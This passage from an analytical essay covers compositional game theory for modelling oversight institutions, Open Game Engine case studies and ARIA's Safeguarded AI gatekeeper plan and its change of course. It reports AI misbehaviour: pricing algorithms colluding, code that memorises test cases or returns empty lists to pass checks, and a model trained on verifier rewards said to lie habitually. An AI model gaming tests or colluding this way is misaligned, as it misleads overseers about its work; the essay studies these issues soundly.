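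- a coplay function, Σ × X × R → S, which passes payoffs back to earlier players;
- a best-response relation, which records which strategies are good replies to which in a given context.

The first three make up a parametrised lens, with the strategy as the parameter. A context is a pair (x, k), where x is what has happened so far and k gives the payoff of each move. The players need no other description of the outside world. Joining two open games end to end makes their players move in turn, and placing them side by side makes the players move at the same time. Either way, each game becomes part of the other's context.

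The 2016 version of open games covers only non-random choices. *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, adds random choices and incomplete information. Models of oversight need both. Random choices matter because a developer can easily evade an inspector who always comes on the same day.

### An inspection game

Suppose a developer can comply with a safety rule, which costs 2, or breach it. Being caught costs 10. Meanwhile, a regulator decides whether to inspect, which costs 1. An undetected breach costs the regulator 5, and an inspection always catches a breach in time to prevent that loss. The developer's payoff comes first:

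| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Developer breaches | −10, −1 | 0, −5 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the developer always complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. The developer then does better by breaching, so the regulator does better by inspecting, and the developer then does better by complying again.

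In equilibrium, both players therefore choose at random, which each will do only if it expects to lose the same amount from either option. Let p be the probability of a breach and q the probability of an inspection. The developer loses 10q on average by breaching and 2 by complying, so q = 0.2. The regulator loses 5p on average by not inspecting and 1 by inspecting, so p = 0.2.

Each player's probability depends on the other player's costs. Doubling the penalty to 20 would halve inspections and leave breaches at 0.2. Halving the cost of an inspection would reduce breaches to 0.1.

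If an appeals body overturns half the penalties, the developer's average penalty when caught falls to 5, so 5q = 2 and q = 0.4. The regulator's costs haven't changed, so the breach rate stays at 0.2, but the regulator has to inspect twice as often to keep it there. If the appeals body overturned more than 80 per cent of penalties, the average penalty would be less than 2, and the developer would breach even if inspection were certain.

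This assumes that an appeal affects only the developer. Suppose instead that the breach goes ahead whenever the developer wins the appeal, so that the regulator loses 5. The regulator's expected loss from inspecting is then 1 + 2.5p, which equals 5p when p = 0.4. Adding the appeals body now doubles the rate of breaches as well as inspections.

### What composition saved

In an open-games model, the developer, the regulator and the appeals body can be separate boxes. Attaching the appeals body changes only the context of the other two, so the developer's payoff from a detected breach is −5 instead of −10. To let breaches go ahead after a successful appeal, the modeller changes only what the appeals body returns to the regulator.

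The old equilibrium doesn't carry over. If inspections stay at 0.2, the developer's expected cost from breaching is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is less than the cost of complying, so the developer always breaches. As Ghani and colleagues point out, the equilibria of a whole game need not come from the equilibria of its parts. The best-response relation does compose, because it covers every context in which a part might be placed. Using it is the same remedy as recording a stage's chance of success along with its expected reward.

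The user still has to find the new equilibrium. CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes the Open Game Engine, the software that implements the theory, as essentially an equilibrium checker. The user proposes strategies, and the engine returns the payoff from each decision and the best alternative. A user who entered 0.2 for both players would learn that the developer should switch, but would have to find 0.4 some other way, such as by trying a range of values.

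In ordinary game theory, changing one or two numbers in a four-cell table gives the same answers. Frey, Hedges and colleagues accept in *Composing games into complex institutions* that their approach offers no new equilibria and no faster way to compute existing ones, but they claim that it makes large games easier to describe and redesign.

Frey and colleagues' main example is irrigation in Nepal, where farmers upstream can leave too little water for those downstream. With three farmers who each have two choices, the game's payoff table has 8 outcomes. Adding a monitor who can work or shirk raises this to 16. Changing the cost of monitoring means editing 8 of the 16, and changing the punishment means editing 7. In the open-games version, either change is a small adjustment to one part of the model. Frey and colleagues tried many variants this way and found that no single incentive made equal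 sharing stable, although some combinations did. The finding applies to a single season, whereas real farmers meet again every year.

A table filled in by hand is a weak comparison, though, because an ordinary program could calculate all 16 outcomes from a formula, and changing the punishment would then mean editing one line. The CyberCat Institute says, without giving measurements, that its models are a hundred times faster and cheaper to build than traditional ones, though not inherently more accurate.

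### AI of Theseus

The payoffs in the inspection game are fixed, but people's values change. Zargham and Hedges, in *AI of Theseus*, proposed to study how an institution could keep adjusting an AI system after its release. They describe the system as a function F : Φ × X → Y, where Φ contains its possible settings. People see an input and the system's output, and judge whether the output is acceptable. Their judgements can depend on things they know but can't supply as data. A feedback mechanism g then uses the collected judgements E to choose new settings:

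φ⁺ = g(φ, E)

The project was to design g. Zargham and Hedges note that updating after every judgement could let people game the system or make it "thrash" back and forth, and that updating on a schedule could cause delays.

A content filter with a single setting, its strictness φ, shows the difficulty. Suppose the users want strictness v, and each update moves the setting by a fraction c of the gap:

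φ⁺ = φ + c(v − φ)

If v stays the same, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − c. At c = 0.5 the gap halves each time. At c = 2.5 it changes sign and grows by half each time, so the filter alternates between too strict and too lax, with growing errors. Small corrections leave a large gap when v keeps rising. If v rises by 1 between updates, the gap before each update settles at 1/c, which is 2 at c = 0.5 and 10 at c = 0.1.

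Zargham and Hedges wanted to identify the stable mechanisms and to consider how to represent minorities. Stability alone doesn't protect a minority. If 90 users want a strictness of 10 and the other 10 want 0, a filter that tracks the average settles at 9. Mechanisms of this kind also can't correct a harm that users don't notice, because E contains only their judgements.

The proposal was to produce a theory, experimental results, and software that institution designers could use without knowing the mathematics. Nobody seems to have carried it out. It doesn't appear in the project list in CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* or in the institute's posts on AI safety, the latest of which is from March 2024.

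### What the Open Game Engine has found

Most of the engine's known uses are in cryptocurrency, where an institution's rules are already computer code. CyberCat Institute's *a software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) analyses a simplified version of the voting that keeps the Ethereum blockchain consistent. A proposer adds a block of transactions, and two validators vote on which block should count as the latest. Following the rules honestly is an equilibrium. But if an attacker releases a delayed block, it is an equilibrium for the validators to vote together for either the honest block or the attacker's. Other researchers had already described this attack.

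20squares, the company that grew out of the engine, has since modelled several financial mechanisms. *Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services* (2023) describes a service that lets users reserve future transaction fees at today's price. Bacha, Genovese and Zahn found that it works only if both buyer and seller are risk-averse. The original paper on the mechanism had already shown this, but they used the engine to add figures for how high the service fee should be. In *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022), a project for the research organisation Flashbots, 20squares delivered a reusable model of block auctions but did not announce a preferred design.

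The use closest to overseeing an institution was for Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards on Ethereum. Customers hold a token called stETH, but holders of another token, LDO, vote on the rules and could approve something that harms the customers. Under dual governance, customers can protest by locking up their stETH. Once they lock 1 per cent of the total, decisions are delayed by a growing amount of time. Once they lock 10 per cent, they can block decisions until they have withdrawn their money.

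According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, 20squares found that the system mostly works as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but may not when a proposal's consequences are unclear. 20squares found no critical vulnerabilities but warned that attackers could stall decisions by repeatedly starting and ending protests.

A second team, CollectifDAO, tested the same rules by simulating many individual customers. The two teams disagreed about the 10 per cent threshold. 20squares considered 10 to 30 per cent workable and suggested raising the threshold to make attacks more expensive. CollectifDAO preferred 7.5 to 12.5 per cent, because customers who react slowly would struggle to reach a higher threshold. Lido's analysts recommended keeping 10 per cent. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes the system as in operation.

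A widely cited 2020 paper found that simple pricing algorithms learn to charge more than the Nash equilibrium price, as if they were colluding. The CyberCat Institute reports that this effect depends on the training method and disappears when the algorithms train independently in simulated markets. This is the engine's most useful finding for AI oversight so far, because it gives competition regulators a specific question to ask about how firms trained their algorithms.

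### Writing down the stakes and the options

A model of oversight needs numbers for what each party stands to lose. Lido's stakes were in tokens that anyone can count, but both teams had to assume how quickly customers would react. 20squares concluded that "Parameters cannot be pinned down by the game theoretic model alone".

The stakes are much harder to estimate for advanced AI. In the inspection game, the breach rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the regulator's loss from an undetected breach. If an inspection costs 1, a loss of 5 gives a breach rate of 20 per cent, and a loss of 500 gives 0.2 per cent. Nobody knows the loss from releasing a dangerous model nearly that precisely. The formula also uses the regulator's own loss, so if the public loses 500 from a breach but the regulator loses only 5, the rate is still 20 per cent.

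Leaving an option out of a model can affect its predictions as much as getting a number wrong. Suppose the developer finds out about each inspection in time to comply. If the regulator doesn't realise this and keeps inspecting 20 per cent of the time, the developer breaches the other 80 per cent of the time. If the regulator does realise, its best policy is to inspect every time, and the developer always complies. The breach rate can therefore be 0, 20 or 80 per cent with the same costs. In a string diagram, the leak is one extra wire from the regulator to the developer, which is easy to add once someone has thought of it.

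### Whether equilibrium predicts behaviour

Even with the right numbers, real players may not reach an equilibrium. If the developer and the regulator take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move, they go round in a circle:

comply, no inspection → breach, no inspection → breach, inspection → comply, inspection → comply, no inspection

Breaches then occur half the time instead of a fifth of the time. A game can also have several equilibria, as the vote on the attacker's block does, and Frey and colleagues say that large games may have hundreds. The pricing result shows that the outcome for learning algorithms can depend on training as well as payoffs.

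The CyberCat Institute's main worry is that AI can also undermine the assumption that players decide separately. Suppose two developers each breach 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, both breach at once 4 per cent of the time. If both follow the advice of the same AI model, that figure could rise to 20 per cent. Whenever both breach at once, a regulator with only enough staff for one inspection would miss one of the breaches.

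One alternative is to observe how AI agents behave under different rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated markets in which groups of language models can settle into harmful coordination. As a remedy, it proposes a public, unchangeable document that lists the permitted states and the sanctions. The Open Game Engine could support similar experiments because modellers can change the algorithm each player uses. The institute said in 2023 that a language model could easily serve as that algorithm.

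Another option is to seek a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting the other players. Bocevska, Petkovic Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, check the security of blockchain protocols with automated logic solvers. One security property is that people who follow the protocol can't lose money, whatever anyone else does. They also split each game into parts, because analysing the whole game doesn't scale to millions of interactions. For overseeing unfamiliar AI agents, a worst-case guarantee would be more reassuring than an equilibrium, though few oversight rules are likely to provide such a guarantee.

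### Whether institution designers would use the tool

The Lido case shows that an institution will commission this kind of analysis and take it seriously. But 20squares built the model, and Lido's analysts worked from 20squares' report. The interface planned for *AI of Theseus* was meant to let designers experiment for themselves. Without it, they need a consultant or someone who can program in Haskell, the specialist language the engine is written in.

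AI regulation is also harder to model than cryptocurrency, because a modeller must first turn legal prose into moves and payoffs. The CyberCat Institute's project list includes no work for an AI developer or regulator. *Mathematics for Governance Design* (2024), the institute's workshop report, claims only that compositional game theory "could plausibly have a role to play" in modelling social situations. Economists also have other tools. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows* describes a recent paper that studies AI agents with hidden preferences and capabilities using mechanism design, the established theory of how to write rules for self-interested players.

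Designers may also have goals that an equilibrium analysis can't weigh. 20squares advised Lido to treat dual governance as a last resort rather than a negotiating tool, so that disputes wouldn't drag on. Lido's analysts rejected the advice because Lido's voters had already approved negotiation as one of the system's goals.

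## How the mathematics would reach practice

A sound certificate or a good model of an institution can make AI safer only if people who build or oversee AI rely on it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has the most detailed plan for getting them to do so. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million and a theory of change that ran from category theory to an international agreement on AI. ARIA has since replaced most of that theory of change.

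### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple set out the first plan in the programme's original thesis. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Teams would adapt general-purpose models to help people write world models and specifications, to search for proofs, and to train networks that are easy to verify.

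Each of the programme's three areas was meant to refute a claim that sceptics make:

- Tools: sceptics say nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. ARIA would build software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write such specifications.
- Machine learning: sceptics say an AI that provably meets a specification couldn't compete. A team would train a controller with proven bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation.
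- Applications: sceptics say nobody would use such a system. An organisation would run one in production.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would persuade scientists and governments to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would have to believe that this could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and that it would meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple estimated that they then expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped success would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent.

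These numbers matter because they determine what kind of game the developers of AI are playing. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let S be what each gets if both hold back:

| S | Type of game | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deadlock | Both prefer racing together to holding back together |
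| 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both would gain from holding back together, but each gains more by racing |
| 6 | Stag hunt | Each does best by holding back, if the other does too |

A shorter wait and larger benefits along the way both raise S, and Dalrymple wanted to raise it far enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. But even at S = 6, a country that holds back alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected payoff is 6p for holding back and 5p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so a country should hold back only if p is at least two-thirds. A successful programme could therefore have made an agreement rational, but the countries would still have needed reasons to trust each other.

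### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give a single organisation £18 million for all the machine-learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but it cancelled the award and redirected the money to tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the abilities the programme was about to pay for, and so thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been worth funding.

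ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in areas such as electricity grids and made cybersecurity the priority. On its programme page, ARIA says AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that powerful AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. The gatekeeper plan needed that hypothesis because a company has less reason to accept a restricted system with guarantees if it can use an equally powerful model directly.

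By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, was blunter in July on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Alignment with Awakening*), saying that the original plan is still technically feasible, but not politically. One reason is a project in China, reported by Reuters, to end the country's dependence on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips. Another is that fewer people now believe the risk of catastrophe is very high. Dalrymple thinks some governments and companies would now rather race than have everyone slow down, which in the example means that S has fallen below 2.

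Resilience doesn't depend on an agreement. A verified firewall makes a water company safer even if no other company installs one and the attacker's AI has no safeguards. But the firewall prevents a much smaller range of harms than a gatekeeper was supposed to. Proofs about code can't prevent attacks that rely on phishing, other deception of people, or compromised suppliers. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals cites estimates that all other attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

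### Which parts of the plan failed

The political part of the route failed before anyone had tested the technical part. No team built a gatekeeper, so the change of plan is not evidence that gatekeepers don't work, and it is even less informative about whether category theory is the right basis for one. The progress that led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning area also supports one of the original premises, that AI would become good at searching for proofs.

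The change shows how much the plan depended on things no theorem could affect. It needed AI to improve slowly enough for the tools to be ready, and governments to prefer a slow, safe path once they knew one existed. Dalrymple estimated in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, which some people thought absurdly optimistic. Dalrymple now says even 2027 would be too late for the original strategy, because the tools would have to exist already.

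The cancellations also removed the two most informative tests. General-purpose models can write code and find proofs, but this doesn't show that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one, since the controllers that perform best may be the hardest to certify. The programme also hasn't shown that an organisation would run a certified system in production. A supply-chain project led by the start-up HASH has come closest. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA reports no deployment so far.

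The economic case probably had little margin as well. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that tasks with a provably unique solution, which could safely be given to a confined superintelligence, generate perhaps 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. The original thesis used a different measure, requiring more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. His estimate still suggests that guarantees would cover only a small part of what people want from AI.

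The original plan treated powerful AI as untrustworthy, like uranium in a containment vessel. Dalrymple now expects many AI systems to be aligned, and wants to give them tools for proving things to one another so that they can form a coalition against rogue AI. This aim depends on such aligned systems existing. Ammann is more cautious and says the programme doesn't require anyone to trust AI blindly, but lists as an open question how much AI can contribute if it turns out to be badly aligned or unreliable.

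### Direct, ecosystem and discursive impact

Ammann now names three pathways to impact. Direct impact means verified systems that the programme itself funds. Ecosystem impact means other people build on its tools after it ends in late 2027. Discursive impact means working examples change what engineers, regulators and AI researchers think is possible.

Most of the direct impact would come from the £20 million cybersecurity call. ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", each with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams will build and verify software for six weeks. An independent "red team" that has watched the whole process then has a week to try to break the software, and the blue teams spend the last week reviewing the attacks and choosing a harder target. The work was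 due to run from September 2026 to November 2027, which allows about eight cycles. In mid-November 2026, ARIA was accepting further proposals but had not yet announced the winners of the first round.

ARIA is betting that AI has made such proofs practical. The seL4 microkernel has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, so each person verified one to two lines per working day on average. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Models have improved since then, but benchmark tasks come with specifications and real systems usually don't. The red team is there partly because an attacker may find a route that the specification omits.

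These projects could be very useful, but we will learn little about category theory from them. Ammann describes the applications area as applying "current capability", and Dalrymple said in July that the programme's work on large-scale world models had produced nothing to try yet. That work should yield useful tools at the end of 2027, by which time the blue teams will have finished. If they succeed, it will probably be with conventional proof tools.

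The mathematics is more important to the ecosystem pathway. ARIA is funding a store for models, specifications and proofs that many AI agents can use at once. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the store could refuse a new statement unless it came with a valid proof. If two agents made incompatible changes, the software would identify the constraint they violated, whereas ordinary version control only shows which lines of text differ. An early version, a combined database and proof assistant called Kolm, is public. Dalrymple says it will be able to import proofs checked by Lean, so users won't have to abandon the most popular tool.

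Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". If a manufacturer sends a regulator a proof that its grid controller is safe, the regulator has to know that the proof describes the installed controller, but the manufacturer may not want to reveal the design. Cryptographers have methods for proving a statement without revealing why it is true, but Ammann says that adapting them to proofs of this size needs more research. Somebody also has to maintain the tools after ARIA's funding ends, and Ammann hasn't settled who.

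HACMS, the US programme whose verified helicopter software withstood expert attackers, is a precedent for research having an impact by influencing debate. ARIA repeatedly cites it as proof that its own plan can work, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But the HACMS demonstration took about a decade to lead to ARIA's plan.

### What the theorists have produced

ARIA's *Funded projects* listed 22 theory projects in September 2026, of which 15 were active. The seven closed ones were:

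- a core representation for the whole programme, led by Ohad Kammar;
- string diagrams for probabilistic processes (Fabio Zanasi);
- learning-theoretic AI safety (Vanessa Kosoy);
- protocols for distributed autonomous processes (Nobuko Yoshida);
- categorical programming (Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs);
- automated reasoning about randomised distributed systems (Alexandra Silva);
- faster calculations for verifying neural networks (Stefano Gogioso).

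ARIA doesn't say why the closed projects ended, and some may have finished. An "active" project isn't necessarily central to the programme. Azimuth reported in November 2025 that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. David Jaz Myers had been expected to integrate everyone's formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. The programme kept a software core for programming with category theory, the double operadic theory of systems, and some example applications.

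The closed project most relevant to categorical cybernetics is the programming project, which belonged to the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, where Hedges is on the staff. Master was still due to build one of the example applications, a tool for Petri nets whose tokens carry data.

The main theoretical output is a document of about 300 pages by Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others that explains how the whole system works. It was due by September 2026, and Dalrymple said in July that it would appear that month. In September, ARIA's project page still listed it as an intended output, and it isn't clear whether it has come out since. The foundations were still changing that summer. In July, Myers and a co-author published *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which gives a new account of how to organise systems by their interfaces and interactions. Myers first described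 this idea in a 2021 paper and an unpublished book.

Some work is closer to practice. The research lab Ink & Switch hosts a public notebook for the programme, which shows how an extended kind of Petri net can represent an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. It also presents alifib, an experimental proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. These examples demonstrate what the formalisms can express, but none of them guarantees anything about a system in use.

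### Slow theory and short forecasts

Theorists often object that it is unfair to expect a theorem to lead directly to a product. Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematics of agents, admits in *How theory can help AI safety* that it's very hard to see how category theory papers would "cause programmers at OpenAI to type different things into their keyboards". But the group argues that theory can help less directly.

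At best, a theory lets people calculate an answer, as Newton's mechanics does for the path of a cannonball. It can also show that something is possible, as E = mc² did for extracting enormous energy from matter, or that something is impractical. Dovetail's example of something impractical is forecasting the weather months ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, an error of 0.1 per cent grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, and instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. Knowing this saves people from attempting such forecasts. Lastly, theory can describe behaviour in general terms, for example by showing that the chance of some outcome shrinks exponentially. Dovetail expects its own work to help mostly in this way.

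A few results in this field already fit the scheme. Capucci and Myers's rule is a calculation that gives the exact connection strength at which two simple systems stop being stable. Another result, the theorem that every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal, shows that one way of detecting agents is impractical. A negative result like this can help quickly, because an auditor who learns that a test is useless can stop using it without new software.

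But all of Dovetail's examples are famous successes. A fair estimate of how often theory leads to practical results must also count the failures, which by Hedges's account include the original cybernetics.

The 2021 summit between AI safety researchers and category theorists shows why the mathematics can be slow to reach practice. Hirsh noticed that when a safety researcher raised a problem, such as how to control AI, a category theorist would question the concept, for instance by asking whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the other way round. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists, and pointed out that mathematicians had resolved paradoxes about sets by replacing a sweeping assumption with explicit structure. But in most of these conversations Hirsh heard no explicit attempt to move from questioning concepts to providing tools. Hirsh suggested a second summit to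 test whether any of the abstractions were useful for AI safety.

The summit may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Myers and Libkind spoke there, Dalrymple recorded an introductory conversation for it, and all three later became central to Safeguarded AI. Even so, if the tools arrive on schedule at the end of 2027, they will come more than six years after the summit.

There may not be that much time again. When ARIA changed course in November 2025, Dalrymple expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought, and said the programme therefore had to make a difference sooner too. If the most dangerous systems arrive in 2027, ARIA's tools will appear at about the same time as the AI they are supposed to make safe, leaving no time for anyone to learn to use them. But Ammann calls the rate of progress uncertain and hard to forecast, so those systems could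 arrive later. Theory that won't be ready until 2030 is worth funding in case they do, provided it doesn't take people away from work that would help in 2027.

### When AI does the mathematics

AI may also help develop the theory sooner. Many open questions in applied category theory look easier than the famous theorems that AI systems have already proved. AI might already be able to settle Baez and Master's conjecture about one-way Petri nets, complete Master's half-finished proof about local safety, or determine whether agents built from active inference can fail to reach true beliefs.

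Faster proofs shorten only part of the path from theory to practice. Suppose a route to safer AI needs three years of theory, two years of software development and three years for regulators and companies to adopt the result. If AI makes the theory and the software ten times faster, the total falls from eight years to three and a half, three of them spent on adoption. If a shortage of theorems has been holding these routes back, faster proofs should soon lead to usable tools, and if they don't, the bottleneck is elsewhere.

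Theorists could still have plenty to do, because much of the work in categorical systems theory is deciding what to define. Those famous theorems already had exact statements, so proving them is weaker evidence that AI can choose good definitions. But it would be rash to rely on this, because an AI that can test the consequences of a thousand definitions in a day might not need much taste to find a good one.

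ARIA's decisions raise the same question. It cancelled the machine-learning grant because it expected the abilities to arrive anyway, then spent the money on tools that AI might also soon be able to design. These decisions are consistent only if AI companies are unlikely to build the tools anyway. That seems plausible for now, because the companies have good commercial reasons to train models that prove theorems, but less reason to build a modelling language that a grid operator and a regulator can both read. People also have to understand and agree on such a language, which takes time however quickly AI can design one.

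### Tools that also train AI

Work intended to make AI safer can also make it more capable. If Symbolica's categorical architecture had outperformed the transformer as its founder promised, rivals could have copied what made it powerful without keeping what made it readable.

The original programme took some precautions against this. Under the 2024 thesis, a single British organisation with strong security would do the machine-learning work. A board would decide what to publish, and much of the research would stay private by default. Dalrymple warned that a method for building AI that provably follows any specification would also work for specifications that ignore the interests of people they affect. The machine-learning area has since been cancelled, so the programme relies on models from companies whose decisions it doesn't control, and its own tools are open source by default.

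Baez has stayed out of the programme partly because of such concerns. In a comment on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez noted that methods for modelling epidemics helped inspire the double operadic theory. Baez was reluctant to develop powerful mathematics and "let history sort out what it gets used for". Capucci replied that category theorists work at too abstract a level to exclude harmful uses, so the best they can do is encourage good ones and be politically active. That is realistic about the mathematics, but ARIA can still choose how to release the software.

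ARIA wants AI companies to train their models on its tools. Dalrymple argued in November 2025 that companies are looking for difficult new training tasks, and that models trained on ARIA's tools will make those tools more valuable. The extra risk is probably modest, because companies already train models to write proofs. Dalrymple also sees a safety advantage, because a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests.

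For example, suppose a model must write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (1, 2), (5, 3) and (4, 4). A program that stores those three answers and returns 0 for everything else passes every test, but a proof checker would reject any proof that it is correct, because the proof has to cover all pairs. The model can still exploit a bad specification, as the sorting program that always returned an empty list did. But an auditor can more easily read a specification than guess which cases the tests miss.

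By July 2026, Dalrymple had become much more sceptical of this kind of training. According to the summary published with The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Dalrymple now advises AI companies against rewarding models for output that an automatic verifier accepts, and blames such training for making OpenAI's o3 model lie habitually. The two positions are compatible if models became dishonest by learning to fool weak verifiers, since a proof checker is hard to fool. They conflict if rewarding models only for getting past a verifier makes them dishonest however good the verifier is. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for valid proofs, and then comparing their honesty on unrelated topics.
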